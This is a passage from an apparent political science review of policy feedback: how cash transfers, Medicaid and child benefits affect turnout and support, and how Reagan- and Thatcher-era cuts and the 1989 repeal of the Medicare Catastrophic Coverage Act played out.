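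More data would be useful for this part of the study, because the difference between the employed and the unemployed is well within what chance could produce. Sorting people by what happened after the experiment began can also undo the balance that random assignment created. Even those who found work quickly had received little extra money by April. Some conditions also remained, since recipients who claimed certain additional benefits, such as a child supplement, still had to look for work.

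Another possible explanation is that the attention of getting a letter about the program was enough to make some recipients vote. Most of the comparison group probably never knew they were part of an experiment. Hirvonen and colleagues reply that the attention would have affected all recipients, not just the middle group. That reply is weak, because almost any encouragement is most likely to affect people who sometimes vote.

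An American experiment tested the effect of cash payments made without any government involvement. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, non-profit organizations gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 people $50 a month. The larger payments had no effect on turnout. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, which covers the same experiment, rules out an effect as large as the usual difference in turnout between richer and poorer people. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of resource effects, in which poor people would vote more if they had more money. Payments may still have slower effects, however. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* reports that unconditional payments to families made children from poorer homes more likely to vote as adults.

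Larger government payments sometimes raise turnout. Hirvonen and colleagues cite research that found this for Alaska's yearly payments from its oil fund and for a cash program in Brazil, though both studies compared whole places over time and could have picked up other local changes. Ternullo's result on Old-Age Assistance is also consistent with this finding. A bigger government check gives people both more money and a bigger stake in what government does, whereas the private experiment gave them only the money.

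Losing benefits may reduce voting. Baicker and Finkelstein mention a study of the American welfare reforms of the 1990s, which pushed people off cash assistance and lowered turnout among poor women. They list it among the findings that benefits reduce voting, but it reads more naturally as evidence that taking benefits away, or attaching harsher conditions to them, reduces voting.

### Who gets the credit

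The New Deal offers a good test of whether traceability matters because it created jobs in two ways. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid people itself, while the Public Works Administration subsidized jobs in private firms. Hamel, in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, found that the directly paid jobs increased support for the Democrats, who had enacted both programs, while the subsidized jobs had no discernible effect on voting. Workers paid by a construction company presumably didn't credit the government for their jobs. But the Works Progress Administration, unlike the Public Works Administration, hired mainly people receiving relief, so traceability may not explain the whole difference.

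The federal earned income tax credit adds to the incomes of low-paid workers, and many states have created their own versions. Rendleman and Yoder, in *Do Government Benefits Affect Officeholders’ Electoral Fortunes?*, used differences in when states adopted the credit to estimate its political effects. They found that it raised the vote share and approval rating of the governor who introduced it, but only in the first years. Even this short-lived effect is surprising, because the money arrives through the tax system and one would expect few people to connect it with a politician. The effect may fade because people associate the credit with the governor while it is news, but later see it as just part of their refund.

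Politicians can get credit for money they didn't provide. In the private cash experiment, recipients came to view their state's governor more favorably. OpenResearch suggests that people in a better mood judge whoever holds office more kindly. Better moods could also explain some of what looks like gratitude in other studies, but they can't explain Hamel's result alone, because subsidized workers had new jobs too.

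Law and Justice, a right-wing populist party in Poland, campaigned in 2015 on a monthly payment of about $125 per child and began paying it six months after winning. Families got it for every child after the first, and poorer families also got it for the first. *When Populists Deliver on Their Promises* (Gromadzki, Sałach and Brzeziński, 2022) compared municipalities that received different amounts per resident. An extra $100 a year per resident raised the share of eligible voters who backed the party in 2019 by nearly 2 percentage points. Most of the gain came from people who had not voted before.

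Governments often send benefits to places that already support them, perhaps to bring out new voters rather than to change minds. *Policy Impact and Voter Mobilization*, which studies compensation for American farmers during the trade war, observes that a loyal area has few opponents to convert. But it may still have many supporters who stay at home.

### The dispute over Mexico

Progresa, which Mexico began in 1997, paid mothers in poor rural households if their children attended school and the family went to medical checkups. The average transfer was about $35 a month, a quarter of such a household's other earnings. In a randomized evaluation, 320 villages joined about two years before another 186. All of them were in the program by the July 2000 presidential election, so the experiment compares long exposure with short exposure rather than with none.

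Although the ruling party, the PRI, lost the election, De La O found that early enrollment raised turnout by 7 percent and the party's vote share by 9 percent. Opposition parties did no better or worse, so she concluded that the program brought PRI supporters to the polls without winning over other voters.

In *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020) reanalyzed De La O's data and found a mistake in how she had matched villages to voting precincts. She had matched them by name, but Mexico's census and electoral offices had named villages separately. One precinct in San Luis Potosí contained six villages with 97 inhabitants in total, but the name matching had placed a town of more than 100,000 people in it. According to Imai and colleagues, 71.3 percent of the precincts in her sample had the wrong population. When they located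 the villages by map coordinates instead, they found no statistically significant effect on turnout or on votes for the PRI.

Imai and colleagues also ran their own experiment on Seguro Popular, a Mexican health insurance program, in 74 matched pairs of areas before the 2006 election. The program did not help the ruling party either. In one simple analysis, the party's vote share was 0.9 points lower in areas with the program, with a standard error of about 2.2, so that estimate alone doesn't rule out a gain of 2 or 3 points. The conclusion also rests on their survey of individual voters. Niño-Zarazúa and Filipovich, in *Campaign externalities, programmatic spending, and voting preferences in rural Mexico*, likewise found that Progresa and its successors had no effect on the presidential elections of 2000 and 2012, and a negative effect in 2006.

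The correction removes the best experimental evidence that cash transfers win votes in Mexico, but it doesn't show that benefits never win votes. Imai and colleagues studied what they call programmatic policies, which often have the support of all major parties and follow rules that the incumbent can't manipulate. Progresa told recipients in its leaflets that their payments had nothing to do with any party. If voters believed this, they had no reason to reward the PRI. Polish voters, by contrast, had good reason to connect the child benefit with Law and Justice.

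Uruguay's PANES, an emergency cash program for poor households, had a large effect on opinion. The government gave each applicant a score and paid those on one side of a cutoff. Households just on either side should be almost identical apart from the money, so comparing them is nearly as good as running a lottery. Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011), in *Government Transfers and Political Support*, found that recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one, and that the difference outlasted the program. But Manacorda and colleagues measured what people said they preferred, not how they voted. De La O warns that recipients may be more willing to praise the government to an interviewer than to vote for it, so the Uruguayan and Mexican results can both be right.

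The results of other studies are also mixed. Gromadzki and colleagues cite a review of ten studies that found conditional cash transfers increased votes for incumbents on average, but also research that found antipoverty programs in Uganda and India reduced support for the governing party.

### What 10 million newly insured adults would add

If the United States extended Medicaid to 10 million more adults, and their turnout rose by the 2.5 percentage points estimated for people who gained coverage through Oregon's lottery, 250,000 more people would vote. The table shows how much this number varies with the Oregon estimate used.

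| Estimate from Oregon, November 2008 | Change in turnout | Extra votes per 10 million adults |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of having Medicaid | 2.5 points | 250,000 |
| Low end of the 95 percent range | −0.2 points | −20,000 |
| High end of the 95 percent range | 5.2 points | 520,000 |
| Effect of being allowed to apply | 0.69 points | 69,000 |

The last row applies if 10 million people become eligible and only about a quarter of them gain coverage as a result. It is the safer guide to a law's likely effect, since laws change eligibility.

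About 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election, so 250,000 votes would have been less than 0.2 percent of the total. If 60 percent of those votes favored the party that expanded Medicaid, its net gain would be 50,000 votes, spread over many states where the result was never in doubt. A few thousand of them could still decide a close race for a governorship or a seat in Congress.

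There is also little reason to expect the Oregon figure to hold elsewhere. The people on the waiting list had asked for insurance, and coverage may raise turnout less among people who would not have signed up. Oregon votes by mail, and the 2008 election was unusually exciting. A national expansion would also prompt campaigns for and against it, which might mobilize opponents as well as recipients. And if the effect fades within two years, as evidence from the 2014 expansion suggests, most of the increase in turnout would be gone by the time a new government tried to reverse the policy.

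### Supporting a program and defending it

The experiments provide much less evidence on whether recipients come to support the program itself. In *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics*, Larsen (2019) collected 578 estimates from 65 published studies of how policies affect individuals' attitudes and participation. More than half were not statistically significant. Across the 94 estimates that he could put on a common scale, a change of one standard deviation in a policy was associated with an average change of 0.13 standard deviations in the outcome, which is a small effect. Effects on participation were larger than effects on general political attitudes, and social policies more often increased support for social policy than reduced it.

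These averages probably overstate the support for the theory. Larsen left out unpublished work, and journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect. Most of the studies also used surveys taken at a single time, so they share the weakness of comparing recipients with everyone else. He adds that many of them measured outcomes with no clear effect on the policy itself. If a labor market program changes people's views on immigration, for example, it is unclear whether that protects the program from being cut.

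Poland better shows how a benefit becomes safe from repeal. By the 2019 election, every party had promised to keep the child payments, although Law and Justice still told voters that its opponents would abolish them. Believing that parents would notice a cut was enough reason for the opposition to make this promise, even if parents had not organized.

The lotteries provide little evidence on whether people act to defend a program, which is the outcome that matters most for entrenchment. Nobody was threatening to take Medicaid away from the winners in Oregon. Finland's municipal councils had no power over a national experiment, so people who voted in the 2017 municipal elections could not have been protecting their payments. By contrast, the older Americans Campbell studied wrote to Congress when the Reagan administration proposed cuts. A benefit could leave turnout unchanged in ordinary years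 and still lead to strong opposition to a cut, or it could raise turnout among people who would do nothing to save it.

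## Attempts to cut the welfare state under Reagan and Thatcher

Whether recipients will defend a program becomes clear only when someone threatens it. Margaret Thatcher, who became Britain's prime minister in 1979, and Ronald Reagan, who became the American president in 1981, threatened a great many programs. Both blamed social spending for their countries' economic troubles. Thatcher was in the stronger position, because a prime minister with a majority in Parliament can pass almost any law, the opposition Labour Party had split, and high unemployment was weakening the unions. Reagan's Republicans controlled the Senate but not the House of Representatives. Pierson's *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) compares the two records program by program and concludes that most of the welfare state survived. The spending totals he compiled fit that conclusion:

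| Social spending | Britain 1978 | Britain 1990 | United States 1978 | United States 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After inflation (1978 = 100) | 100 | 122 | 100 | 135 |
| Share of GDP | 24.1% | 23.0% | 11.2% | 11.3% |
| Share of all government spending | 54.7% | 57.0% | 52.8% | 49.4% |

In both countries, social spending as a share of GDP rose in the recession of the early 1980s, fell as the economy recovered, and by 1992 had risen again, to 27 percent in Britain and 13 percent in the United States. The American figures cover federal spending only. Although the totals stayed fairly steady, some programs shrank a great deal and others grew.

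### Ways to avoid blame

Governments can claim credit for creating benefits, but mostly try to avoid blame when they cut them. Pierson (1996), in *The New Politics of the Welfare State*, argues that this makes the politics of cutting welfare programs different from the politics of expanding them. Strong unions and left-wing parties may have built the welfare state, but it can outlast their decline because its programs have acquired their own defenders. He cites an estimate that almost half the electorate in many countries received benefits or wages from the welfare state.

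Pierson describes three strategies for making cuts despite opposition. Obfuscation makes a loss hard to notice or trace to the government. A government can shrink a benefit slightly every year, cut payments to hospitals and let them charge patients more, or pass a law that takes effect in fifteen years. Division means cutting benefits for only some recipients, so that the rest have little reason to fight. Compensation means offering likely opponents something in return, such as an exemption for current recipients or a subsidy for a private replacement.

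All three strategies have drawbacks for the government that uses them. Slow cuts save little at first, and a later government can stop them. Dividing recipients tends to make the rules more complicated and can weaken the incentive to work. Compensation uses up money that the cut was meant to save.

### American aid to the poor

In 1981 the Reagan administration put its spending cuts into a single bill, so members of Congress could vote for the president's economic program without voting separately against each benefit. The bill cut federal spending on Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main cash benefit for poor families, by about $680 million a year and may have removed as many as 500,000 families from the program. Close to a million of the 20 million people receiving food stamps stood to lose them. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the cuts of 1981 and 1982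 together reduced food stamp spending by 13 percent between 1982 and 1985.

The administration could not repeat this success. In 1982 it asked Congress to cut a further $1.2 billion from AFDC and $2.3 billion from food stamps, but a deep recession had begun and sympathy for the poor had grown. Congress cut about $100 million a year from AFDC and $500 million from food stamps. Democrats gained House seats that November, and Congress then stopped taking Reagan's requests seriously. By 1990 the average food stamp benefit was more than 10 percent higher, after inflation, than ten years earlier. Spending on the earned income tax credit rose from $2 billion to $7 billion over the same decade.

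The recipients are unlikely to have brought this about by themselves, since poor people vote less and had few organizations. Pierson argues that these programs were already so small and strict that further cuts saved little and made Reagan look heartless. He therefore rejects the common view that programs for the poor are always the easiest to cut. A conservative government also has more to gain from cutting middle-class benefits, because these benefits cost more and compete with private insurance.

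### Social Security in 1981 and 1983

Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, wanted Social Security cuts that would reduce the federal deficit at once. He told a journalist that he had no interest in spending "a lot of political capital solving some other guy's ..." His plan called for about $45 billion in cuts. Nearly half would have come from reducing the pensions of people who retired early, starting in January 1982. Pierson puts the reduction at 25 percent. It would have affected 1.4 million people, many of whom had already planned their retirement.

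The White House had the health secretary, Richard Schweiker, announce the plan as his own in May 1981, but Democrats immediately blamed Reagan. The Republican-controlled Senate voted 96 to 0 against any "unfair" or "precipitous" cuts. The losses would have been large, immediate and easy to trace, and the plan offered the people affected nothing in return.

Two years later Congress did cut Social Security. Reagan had appointed a commission, with some members chosen by the leaders of Congress, that would report only after the 1982 elections. Its key members negotiated a compromise with his aides. Congress raised the retirement age, delayed a cost-of-living increase, brought forward planned payroll tax increases, and made up to half of benefits taxable for single people with incomes of $25,000 or more and couples with $32,000 or more. It did not index these thresholds, so inflation would expose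 more pensioners to the tax every year. Pierson cites projections that the package would reduce the pension of a low earner retiring at 65 from 63.8 percent of previous earnings in 1985 to 51 percent in 2030, and that of an average earner from 40.9 to 35.8 percent.

Social Security's defenders accepted cuts in 1983 after blocking them in 1981, probably mainly because the trust fund was nearly empty. Members of Congress can usually protect pensions by doing nothing, but in 1983 doing nothing would have interrupted the checks, so every politician needed a deal. The commission also spread the blame across both parties, and the largest losses fell on people who were then far from retirement.

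Later attempts support this explanation, since fear about the deficit did not have the same effect as an empty trust fund. In 1985 Senate Republicans passed a one-year freeze on cost-of-living increases by 50 votes to 49, but Reagan abandoned it in a bargain with House Democrats. When the stock market crashed in October 1987, he offered to negotiate over everything in the budget except Social Security.

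### Slow cuts to the British basic pension

Britain paid a flat-rate basic pension to every pensioner who had made enough contributions. From 1973 the government raised it each year in line with wages or prices, whichever had risen more. In 1980 Thatcher's government linked it to prices alone. Wages usually grow faster than prices, so pensioners would keep their purchasing power but fall further behind people in work.

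Suppose that the average wage is £400 a week, the pension is £100, and wages grow 2 percent a year faster than prices. In constant prices, the two rules give these results:

| Years after the change | Average wage | Pension linked to wages | Pension linked to prices | Price-linked pension as a share of the average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £400 | £100 | £100 | 25% |
| 1 | £408 | £102 | £100 | 24.5% |
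| 10 | £488 | £122 | £100 | 20.5% |
| 20 | £594 | £149 | £100 | 16.8% |
| 40 | £883 | £221 | £100 | 11.3% |

Under price indexation, the pensioner is £2 a week worse off in the first year than under the old rule. After forty years, the pension is worth less than half of what it would have been. To reach the same ratio of pension to wage immediately, a government would have to cut the pension from £100 to £45, which no elected government would survive. Price indexation lowers the ratio gradually and requires only one vote.

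By 1988, eight years after Britain stopped linking pensions to earnings, a married pensioner received £65.90 a week instead of £79.90, a reduction of 17.5 percent. The change was saving the government £4 billion a year. There was little protest. Ministers could truthfully say that they had protected the pension's real value, and British pensioners had no organization comparable to AARP in the United States, which had 28 million members by the late 1980s. Pierson warned that a slow cut like this could be reversed. Britain restored a link to earnings in 2011, but without first making up the three decades of lost growth.

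### SERPS and the unfinished pension

The basic pension was low, so in 1975 a Labour government, with Conservative support, added the State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme (SERPS). Under SERPS, workers built up a second pension based on their pay, unless their employer "contracted out" by offering a private one. In June 1985 Thatcher's government proposed to abolish SERPS for younger workers and require them and their employers to pay into private pensions instead.

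Labour and the unions objected, but so did the government's usual allies. Workers and employers would have faced the same double payment that obstructs private accounts in the United States. The *Financial Times* put the extra cost to employers at £1.5 billion to £2 billion a year. Insurance companies did not want millions of low-paid customers with irregular earnings. The Treasury had hoped for savings but would have had to pay higher pension contributions for public employees and give more tax relief.

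The government withdrew the proposal and weakened SERPS instead. Under the new formula, a SERPS pension would be 20 percent of qualifying earnings averaged over a whole career, rather than 25 percent of the average over the best twenty years (Pierson 1992, *"Policy Feedbacks" and Political Change*). A worker who averaged £12,000 in the best twenty years and £9,000 over a career would receive £1,800 a year instead of £3,000. Surviving spouses would inherit half the pension instead of all of it. The government phased in these changes for people retiring after 2000, so existing pensioners' payments were not cut.

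The Thatcher government also paid people to leave SERPS, the state earnings-related pension scheme. Workers who newly contracted out received an extra rebate worth 2 percent of their earnings until 1993. By the end of 1990, some 4 million people had taken out personal pensions, about three-quarters of them in their mid-thirties or younger. The projected cost of SERPS in 2021 fell from £16.4 billion to £7.1 billion. But Pierson cites an estimate by the National Audit Office, the government's auditor, that by 1993 the reform would have cost £5.9 billion more in lost revenue than it had saved on SERPS.

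### Why Britain cut pensions more

Pierson attributes the different results mainly to the pension systems the two governments inherited. SERPS was only a few years old and had hardly any pensioners. Social Security had been paying pensions for four decades, and it needed most of its payroll tax for people who had already retired. John Major, then a junior minister, told Parliament that "every year of delay leaves people clocking up expensive rights." A government that had waited another twenty years would probably have found SERPS as difficult to replace as Social Security.

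The design of each system also affected how visible a cut would be. Nearly all older Americans depended on one program, so a threat to it affected them all. British pensioners relied on different mixtures of the basic pension, SERPS, private pensions and means-tested aid. Contracting out already existed, so making it more attractive looked like a minor adjustment.

Another explanation for the gap between Thatcher's and Reagan's results is that she could pass laws he could not. Pierson replies that concentrated power also concentrates blame, and that her majority did not save the 1985 abolition proposal. This is a fair point about abolition, but the majority surely helped with the cuts that did pass. With only two countries that differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much of the gap each difference explains. Comparing programs within Britain is more convincing, because the same government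 with the same powers managed to cut some but not others.

### Council houses and their buyers

In 1979 nearly a third of British households rented their homes from local councils. The Housing Act of 1980 gave tenants of at least three years the right to buy their homes at a discount of up to half the market value. The government later increased the maximum discount to 60 percent for houses and 70 percent for flats. Tenants bought almost 1.5 million homes, a fifth of the stock, within a decade. The sales raised £17.5 billion between 1979 and 1989.

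While tenants were buying their homes, the government reduced its subsidies to councils, and council rents rose by about 40 percent after inflation between 1979 and 1984. Poor tenants could claim a means-tested housing benefit, but the government repeatedly tightened it. In 1982 a single tenant paying £30 a week in rent could earn almost £200 a week before losing all help, but by 1989 the limit had fallen to slightly over £100. Better-off tenants, who might have led a campaign against these changes, could buy their homes instead. The losers were mostly people who would have needed a council home later and had no way of knowing it at the time.

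A cut can create a group of voters who want to keep it. Labour's 1983 manifesto promised to end the discounts for tenants who bought their council homes and to let councils buy back homes they had sold. After a heavy defeat that year, the party dropped its opposition to the sales. Owners of personal pensions gave the party a similar reason to keep the new pension rules.

Pierson cites research by Anthony Heath and Geoffrey Garrett, who found that tenants who bought their homes voted Conservative more often than those who did not, but that most of this difference existed before they bought. The sales were hard to reverse because 1.5 million households now owned homes they would fight to keep, whichever party they supported.

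American housing aid was much smaller and also easy to cut. Congress authorized it year by year, and the administration mainly stopped financing additional homes while letting existing tenants stay in theirs.

### Unemployment benefit and the health service

Thatcher's government cut unemployment benefit repeatedly, even though the rise in British unemployment from 5 percent in 1979 to 12.5 percent in 1983 might have produced a large group of people ready to defend it. The government abolished the earnings-related supplement, made the benefit taxable and tightened the conditions for receiving it. The economists Anthony Atkinson and John Micklewright counted at least seventeen significant changes by 1988, most of them unfavorable to recipients. The share of unemployed people who had to rely on means-tested aid rose from 52 percent in 1980–81 to 74 percent in 1986–87.

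Unemployment benefits can have many recipients but still lack a strong constituency if most recipients expect to need them only briefly. People who lose their jobs usually hope to find work, so they seldom organize around the benefit, and people in secure jobs rarely expect to need it. That left the unions to defend it, but they were losing members and fighting the government on other matters.

The National Health Service was harder to cut because it provides care to everyone and charges little or nothing for it. In 1982 someone leaked a report by the government's policy staff that considered replacing it with compulsory private insurance. The reaction was so hostile that Thatcher promised the service was "safe with us." A cabinet review in 1988 considered similar ideas but settled for competition among providers inside the public system.

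Private medicine was also expensive. Between 1981 and 1983 private insurance premiums rose 61 percent, while retail prices rose 14 percent. Council tenants could see the discount on buying their homes before they noticed any shortage of council housing, but patients would have found private care attractive only after the public service got worse. The number of people with private medical insurance roughly tripled during the 1980s, but many probably saw it as an addition to the health service.

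### What the spending totals miss

Total spending can mislead about whether a government has cut a program. If the number of unemployed people grows to two and a half times its earlier level and the government cuts each person's benefit by 30 percent, spending on unemployment benefit still rises by 75 percent.

Korpi and Palme (2003) objected to Pierson's account in *New Politics and Class Politics in the Context of Austerity and Globalization*. They measured what share of a typical worker's wage would be replaced by insurance against sickness, work accidents and unemployment in eighteen countries from 1975 to 1995. They found substantial cuts to these entitlements in several countries, with some of the deepest in Britain, and left-wing governments were less likely to make them. These findings suggest that the strength of parties and unions still mattered a great deal.

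Korpi and Palme make a stronger case than Pierson on British unemployment benefit. Pierson describes the cuts in detail, yet his summary rates the success of retrenchment in income support as "low." But he considered delayed effects and changes in program rules as well as spending, and he accepts that weaker unions left unemployment insurance exposed. Korpi and Palme's three programs also exclude pensions and health care, which cost much more. They provide strong evidence about benefits that workers claim during a crisis in their lives, but little about the programs that most voters expect to use.

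Hacker (2004) argued in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* that American social protection weakened through drift while the major programs remained formally intact. Employers offered less secure health coverage, for instance, and the government did not fill the gap. Opponents of social programs only had to block the laws that would have kept protection up to date.

AFDC is an example of drift. States set the benefits and did not have to raise them with inflation, so their value had been falling since the early 1970s, well before Reagan. The share of unemployed Americans receiving unemployment insurance also fell, from 50 percent in 1980 to 32 percent in 1988. A study for the Department of Labor attributed 22 to 39 percent of this decline to changes in state rules and 11 to 16 percent to the new federal tax on benefits. Other researchers disputed these estimates, which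 leave roughly half or more of the decline to other causes. Drift may explain some of the remainder, but changes in the mix of unemployed workers could also explain it.

One problem with Hacker's measure is that almost any failure to meet a new need can count as a cut. The measure is most persuasive where a program once covered a risk and then covered less of it, as AFDC did. The British pension change of 1980 falls between drift and an ordinary cut, since Parliament passed a law that made the pension erode without further legislation.

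Pierson also counts policies that make later cuts more likely. Reagan's 1981 tax law indexed income tax brackets to inflation, so inflation would no longer bring in extra revenue unnoticed and Congress would have to vote openly for higher taxes. Deficits also made new spending harder to propose. Thatcher's tax policy had the opposite effect. Central government revenue rose from 33.8 to 37 percent of GDP between 1979–80 and 1988–89, partly because she relied more on sales tax and payroll contributions, which voters notice less than income tax.

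### Public opinion in the 1980s

Reagan and Thatcher both took office when voters had soured on parts of the welfare state. In 1974, 34 percent of British voters thought welfare benefits too generous and 24 percent thought them not generous enough. By 1979 the figures were 50 and 17 percent. Opinion reversed as the cuts began, and support for spending grew even when interviewers mentioned the cost in taxes. American support for social programs also started to recover in 1981, and by the mid-1980s it was roughly back to its early 1970s level. In one survey, 76 percent of Americans wanted to maintain or increase spending on food stamps, the least popular program it covered.

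Both theories predict such a shift after cuts, so the shift is not evidence for one over the other. The sociologist Peter Taylor-Gooby found that support in Britain grew in every social and political group, including the well-off. This would favor the thermostat if only some groups had benefited from the programs, but nearly everyone used the health service and expected a pension.

Social spending rose in both countries even after adjusting for inflation, so if people had been responding to total spending, they should have wanted less of it. They may instead have been reacting to the cuts they heard about, or to the growing number of unemployed and poor people around them. In Britain, the share of households with less than half the average income rose from 9 percent in 1979 to 19 percent in 1987. Such an increase in poverty could raise the level of spending people prefer even if no program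 had changed.

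## The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act and other programs repealed despite their beneficiaries

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act became law under Reagan on July 1, 1988. It extended Medicare, the health insurance program for older and disabled Americans, to cover very large medical bills, and was the program's biggest expansion since 1973. Congress repealed it in November 1989 after a revolt by older people, most of whom stood to gain from it. The same age group had helped defeat cuts to Social Security in 1981, so the theory of self-reinforcing feedback implies that they would defend a new benefit too.

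### New benefits and new premiums

Medicare in 1988 covered ordinary illnesses better than disastrous ones. It limited the hospital days it paid for, charged patients part of the cost from the sixty-first day, and set no limit on what they could owe for doctors' services. It paid for very few prescription drugs outside the hospital. In *The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, Christensen and Kasten (1988) estimated that patients with very long hospital stays and no other insurance owed more than $8,100 on average. The full law would have reduced that by more than $6,500.

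The benefits were to arrive in stages. Unlimited hospital care, after a yearly deductible of $560, began in January 1989. A cap of $1,370 on what a patient could owe for doctors' services and other outpatient care would follow in 1990. General drug coverage would start in 1991, with patients at first paying half of any cost above $600.

Reagan had agreed to the expansion only if older people paid for it themselves, according to Patashnik and Zelizer in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*. His health secretary had proposed a package with a flat premium. Congress more than doubled the package and added a second premium that rose with income. The flat premium was $4 a month in 1989, was to rise to $10.20 in 1993, and would cover 37 percent of the cost. The second, called the "supplemental premium," would cover the rest. It was a surtax equal to 15 percent of a person's federal income tax in 1989,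 up to $800. By 1993 the rate would be 28 percent and the maximum $1,050. People who owed less than $150 in income tax did not have to pay it.

A retiree who owed $2,000 in income tax would pay $300 in supplemental premium and $48 in flat premiums in 1989. With the same tax bill in 1993, he would pay $560 and about $122. He could avoid the flat premium by giving up Medicare's coverage of doctors' bills, but he would still owe the supplemental premium.

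Christensen and Kasten expected 36 percent of enrollees to owe the supplemental premium in 1989 and 5 percent to owe the maximum. They also estimated how each income group would have fared if the whole law had been in force in 1988, allowing for other insurance:

| Enrollees, from poorest to richest | Average income per person | Change in yearly medical costs | Change in yearly premiums | Net change |
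|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest tenth | $2,881 | −$243 | −$139 | −$382 |
| Next fifth | $5,623 | −$160 | −$34 | −$194 |
| Next fifth | $8,575 | −$113 | +$23 | −$90 |
| Next fifth | $12,604 | −$112 | +$89 | −$22 |
| Next fifth | $19,579 | −$101 | +$302 | +$202 |
| Richest tenth | $52,291 | −$91 | +$522 | +$431 |

The bottom 70 percent of enrollees would have come out ahead on average, but in any given year most people would have paid the premium without drawing on the new benefits. Even with all the provisions in force, only about 22 percent of enrollees a year would have qualified for larger payments. The hospital provisions, which made up nearly all of the 1989 benefits, would have helped about 4 percent.

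The premiums also started well ahead of the benefits. In 1989 enrollees owed an average of $12.12 a month for new benefits worth $5.17, and the two amounts would not come close to matching until 1991. Congress prudently wanted a reserve before the expensive benefits began, but this meant that older people's first experience of the law was mostly of paying for it.

Many enrollees also had similar coverage already. About 62 percent had "medigap" insurance, private policies that pay what Medicare doesn't, and a former employer paid some or all of the cost for about a third of them. Another 10 percent had Medicaid. Medigap usually left out drugs, so the new law's drug coverage did offer policyholders something. The law also required insurers to stop duplicating the new benefits and encouraged them to lower their prices, but Christensen and Kasten were unsure that policyholders would receive the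 full value. Retirees whose former employers paid for medigap had little to gain from lower prices.

### The revolt and the repeal

The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the supplemental premium set off protests across the country and that anger about it overshadowed any enthusiasm for the benefits. In August 1989, elderly protesters in Chicago surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, chairman of the House tax-writing committee, and he fled on foot. AARP, which had supported the law, faced a rebellion among its members.

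Opponents falsely told older people that all of them would have to pay $800, which helps explain why the revolt spread. Patashnik and Zelizer note that support fell even among low-income people, who had the most to gain. But the better-off had a real grievance. By Christensen and Kasten's figures, the richest tenth would have paid 3.7 times what their new benefits were worth. Patashnik and Zelizer write that even $800 was less than the insurance value of the benefits, but that was true only of Medicare as a whole, which remained heavily subsidized for everyone, and not of the new coverage.

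Lawmakers looked for a compromise through most of 1989. Lloyd Bentsen, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, responded to new estimates that the supplemental premium would bring in more than expected by suggesting that its 1989 maximum could fall from $800 to $500, according to the Pink Sheet's *Medicare Catastrophic Care Premiums May Be Reduced*. The Senate Finance Committee's *Open Executive Session to Consider Legislation Reforming the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act* shows that senators also considered letting people opt out of both the supplemental premium and the new benefits. That would have answered the complaint about paying twice, but those who paid the most were the most likely to leave. *The Medicare Tax Revolt of 1989*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposed keeping the hospital benefits and the flat premium and dropping everything else.

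California Healthline's *When Health Repeal Was Catastrophic* reports that Congress had passed the law by 328 votes to 72 in the House and 86 to 11 in the Senate. In September 1989 a group of senators, with White House support, still vowed to resist repeal. The House voted for repeal in October by 360 votes to just over 60, the Los Angeles Times reported. The Senate tried to save some of the benefits, but the House held out. Waxman (1989), a Democratic congressman, writes in *A Catastrophic Attempt to Do Better* that the final vote for repeal came just before dawn in the session's last hours, by about the same margin that had enacted the law.

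The government refunded the supplemental premiums it had already collected. Most people would have paid theirs with a tax return due in April 1990, so they were protesting before they had paid. Congress kept the law's Medicaid provisions, which required states to pay Medicare's premiums and charges for poor enrollees. These provisions helped the group with the least political influence, but they did not require other pensioners to pay a special premium. When Congress added drug coverage to Medicare in 2003, it made enrollment voluntary and funded the coverage mostly from general revenue.

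This repeal does not fit the thermostatic model. Most of the new coverage had not started, so the public could hardly have been reacting to too much of it.

### How a policy turns people against it

In 2015 the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three mechanisms of self-undermining feedback. *Policy Feedback and the Politics of the Affordable Care Act* (Béland, Rocco and Waddan 2019) summarizes their argument, and *Unraveling from Within* (Oberlander and Weaver 2015) lists conditions that strengthen each mechanism.

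Politicians may fail to predict or consider the losses a policy will impose on organized interests. For example, employers who once supported a pension program may turn against it when an aging population makes it more expensive. Such opposition is more likely if large costs fall on particular groups soon after enactment, if those groups were already united around an earlier benefit they feel entitled to, and if the beneficiaries are unorganized and each gain only a little. Opponents also do better when they can challenge an important provision in court.

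The 1988 law met all of these conditions except the legal one. Its costs could be foreseen, since Congress had written the rates into the law and Christensen and Kasten published their estimates of the losses thirteen months before the repeal. But Congress seems to have overlooked how retirees with employer-paid insurance would feel about paying for coverage they already had.

Politicians and other prominent figures can also persuade voters that they are losing something under the existing policy. People feel losses more keenly than gains, so this works best when the losses are easy to see because they fall on one group or at one time. Leaders must also have an electoral reason to attack the program or to call its recipients undeserving. The $800 claim, for example, was simple and frightening, although only one enrollee in twenty would have owed that much. The gain for most people was a somewhat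 lower risk of financial ruin, which was harder to see.

The third mechanism is a wider menu of alternatives. When a policy produces bad results, officials and experts search for something to replace it. They are more likely to look beyond small repairs if expertise comes from several sources and earlier repairs have failed. Weaver (2010), in *Paths and Forks or Chutes and Ladders*, likewise argues that the prospects for major change depend partly on whether governments can patch the existing policy. In 1989 every patch that lowered the supplemental premium also cut funding for the benefits. Repeal was unusually easy by comparison because the old Medicare and the medigap policies still existed, whereas Social Security's critics have never had such a simple way to return to earlier arrangements.

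None of these mechanisms is usually enough to bring down a policy. Oberlander and Weaver point out that the American system has so many veto points that a problem can persist for years despite severe dissatisfaction. A veto point protects a program, however, only if someone with the power to use it is willing to do so. The law's supporters in the Senate had a chance to block repeal, but few of the people who would have benefited from the law were asking them to.

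### The abolition of AFDC

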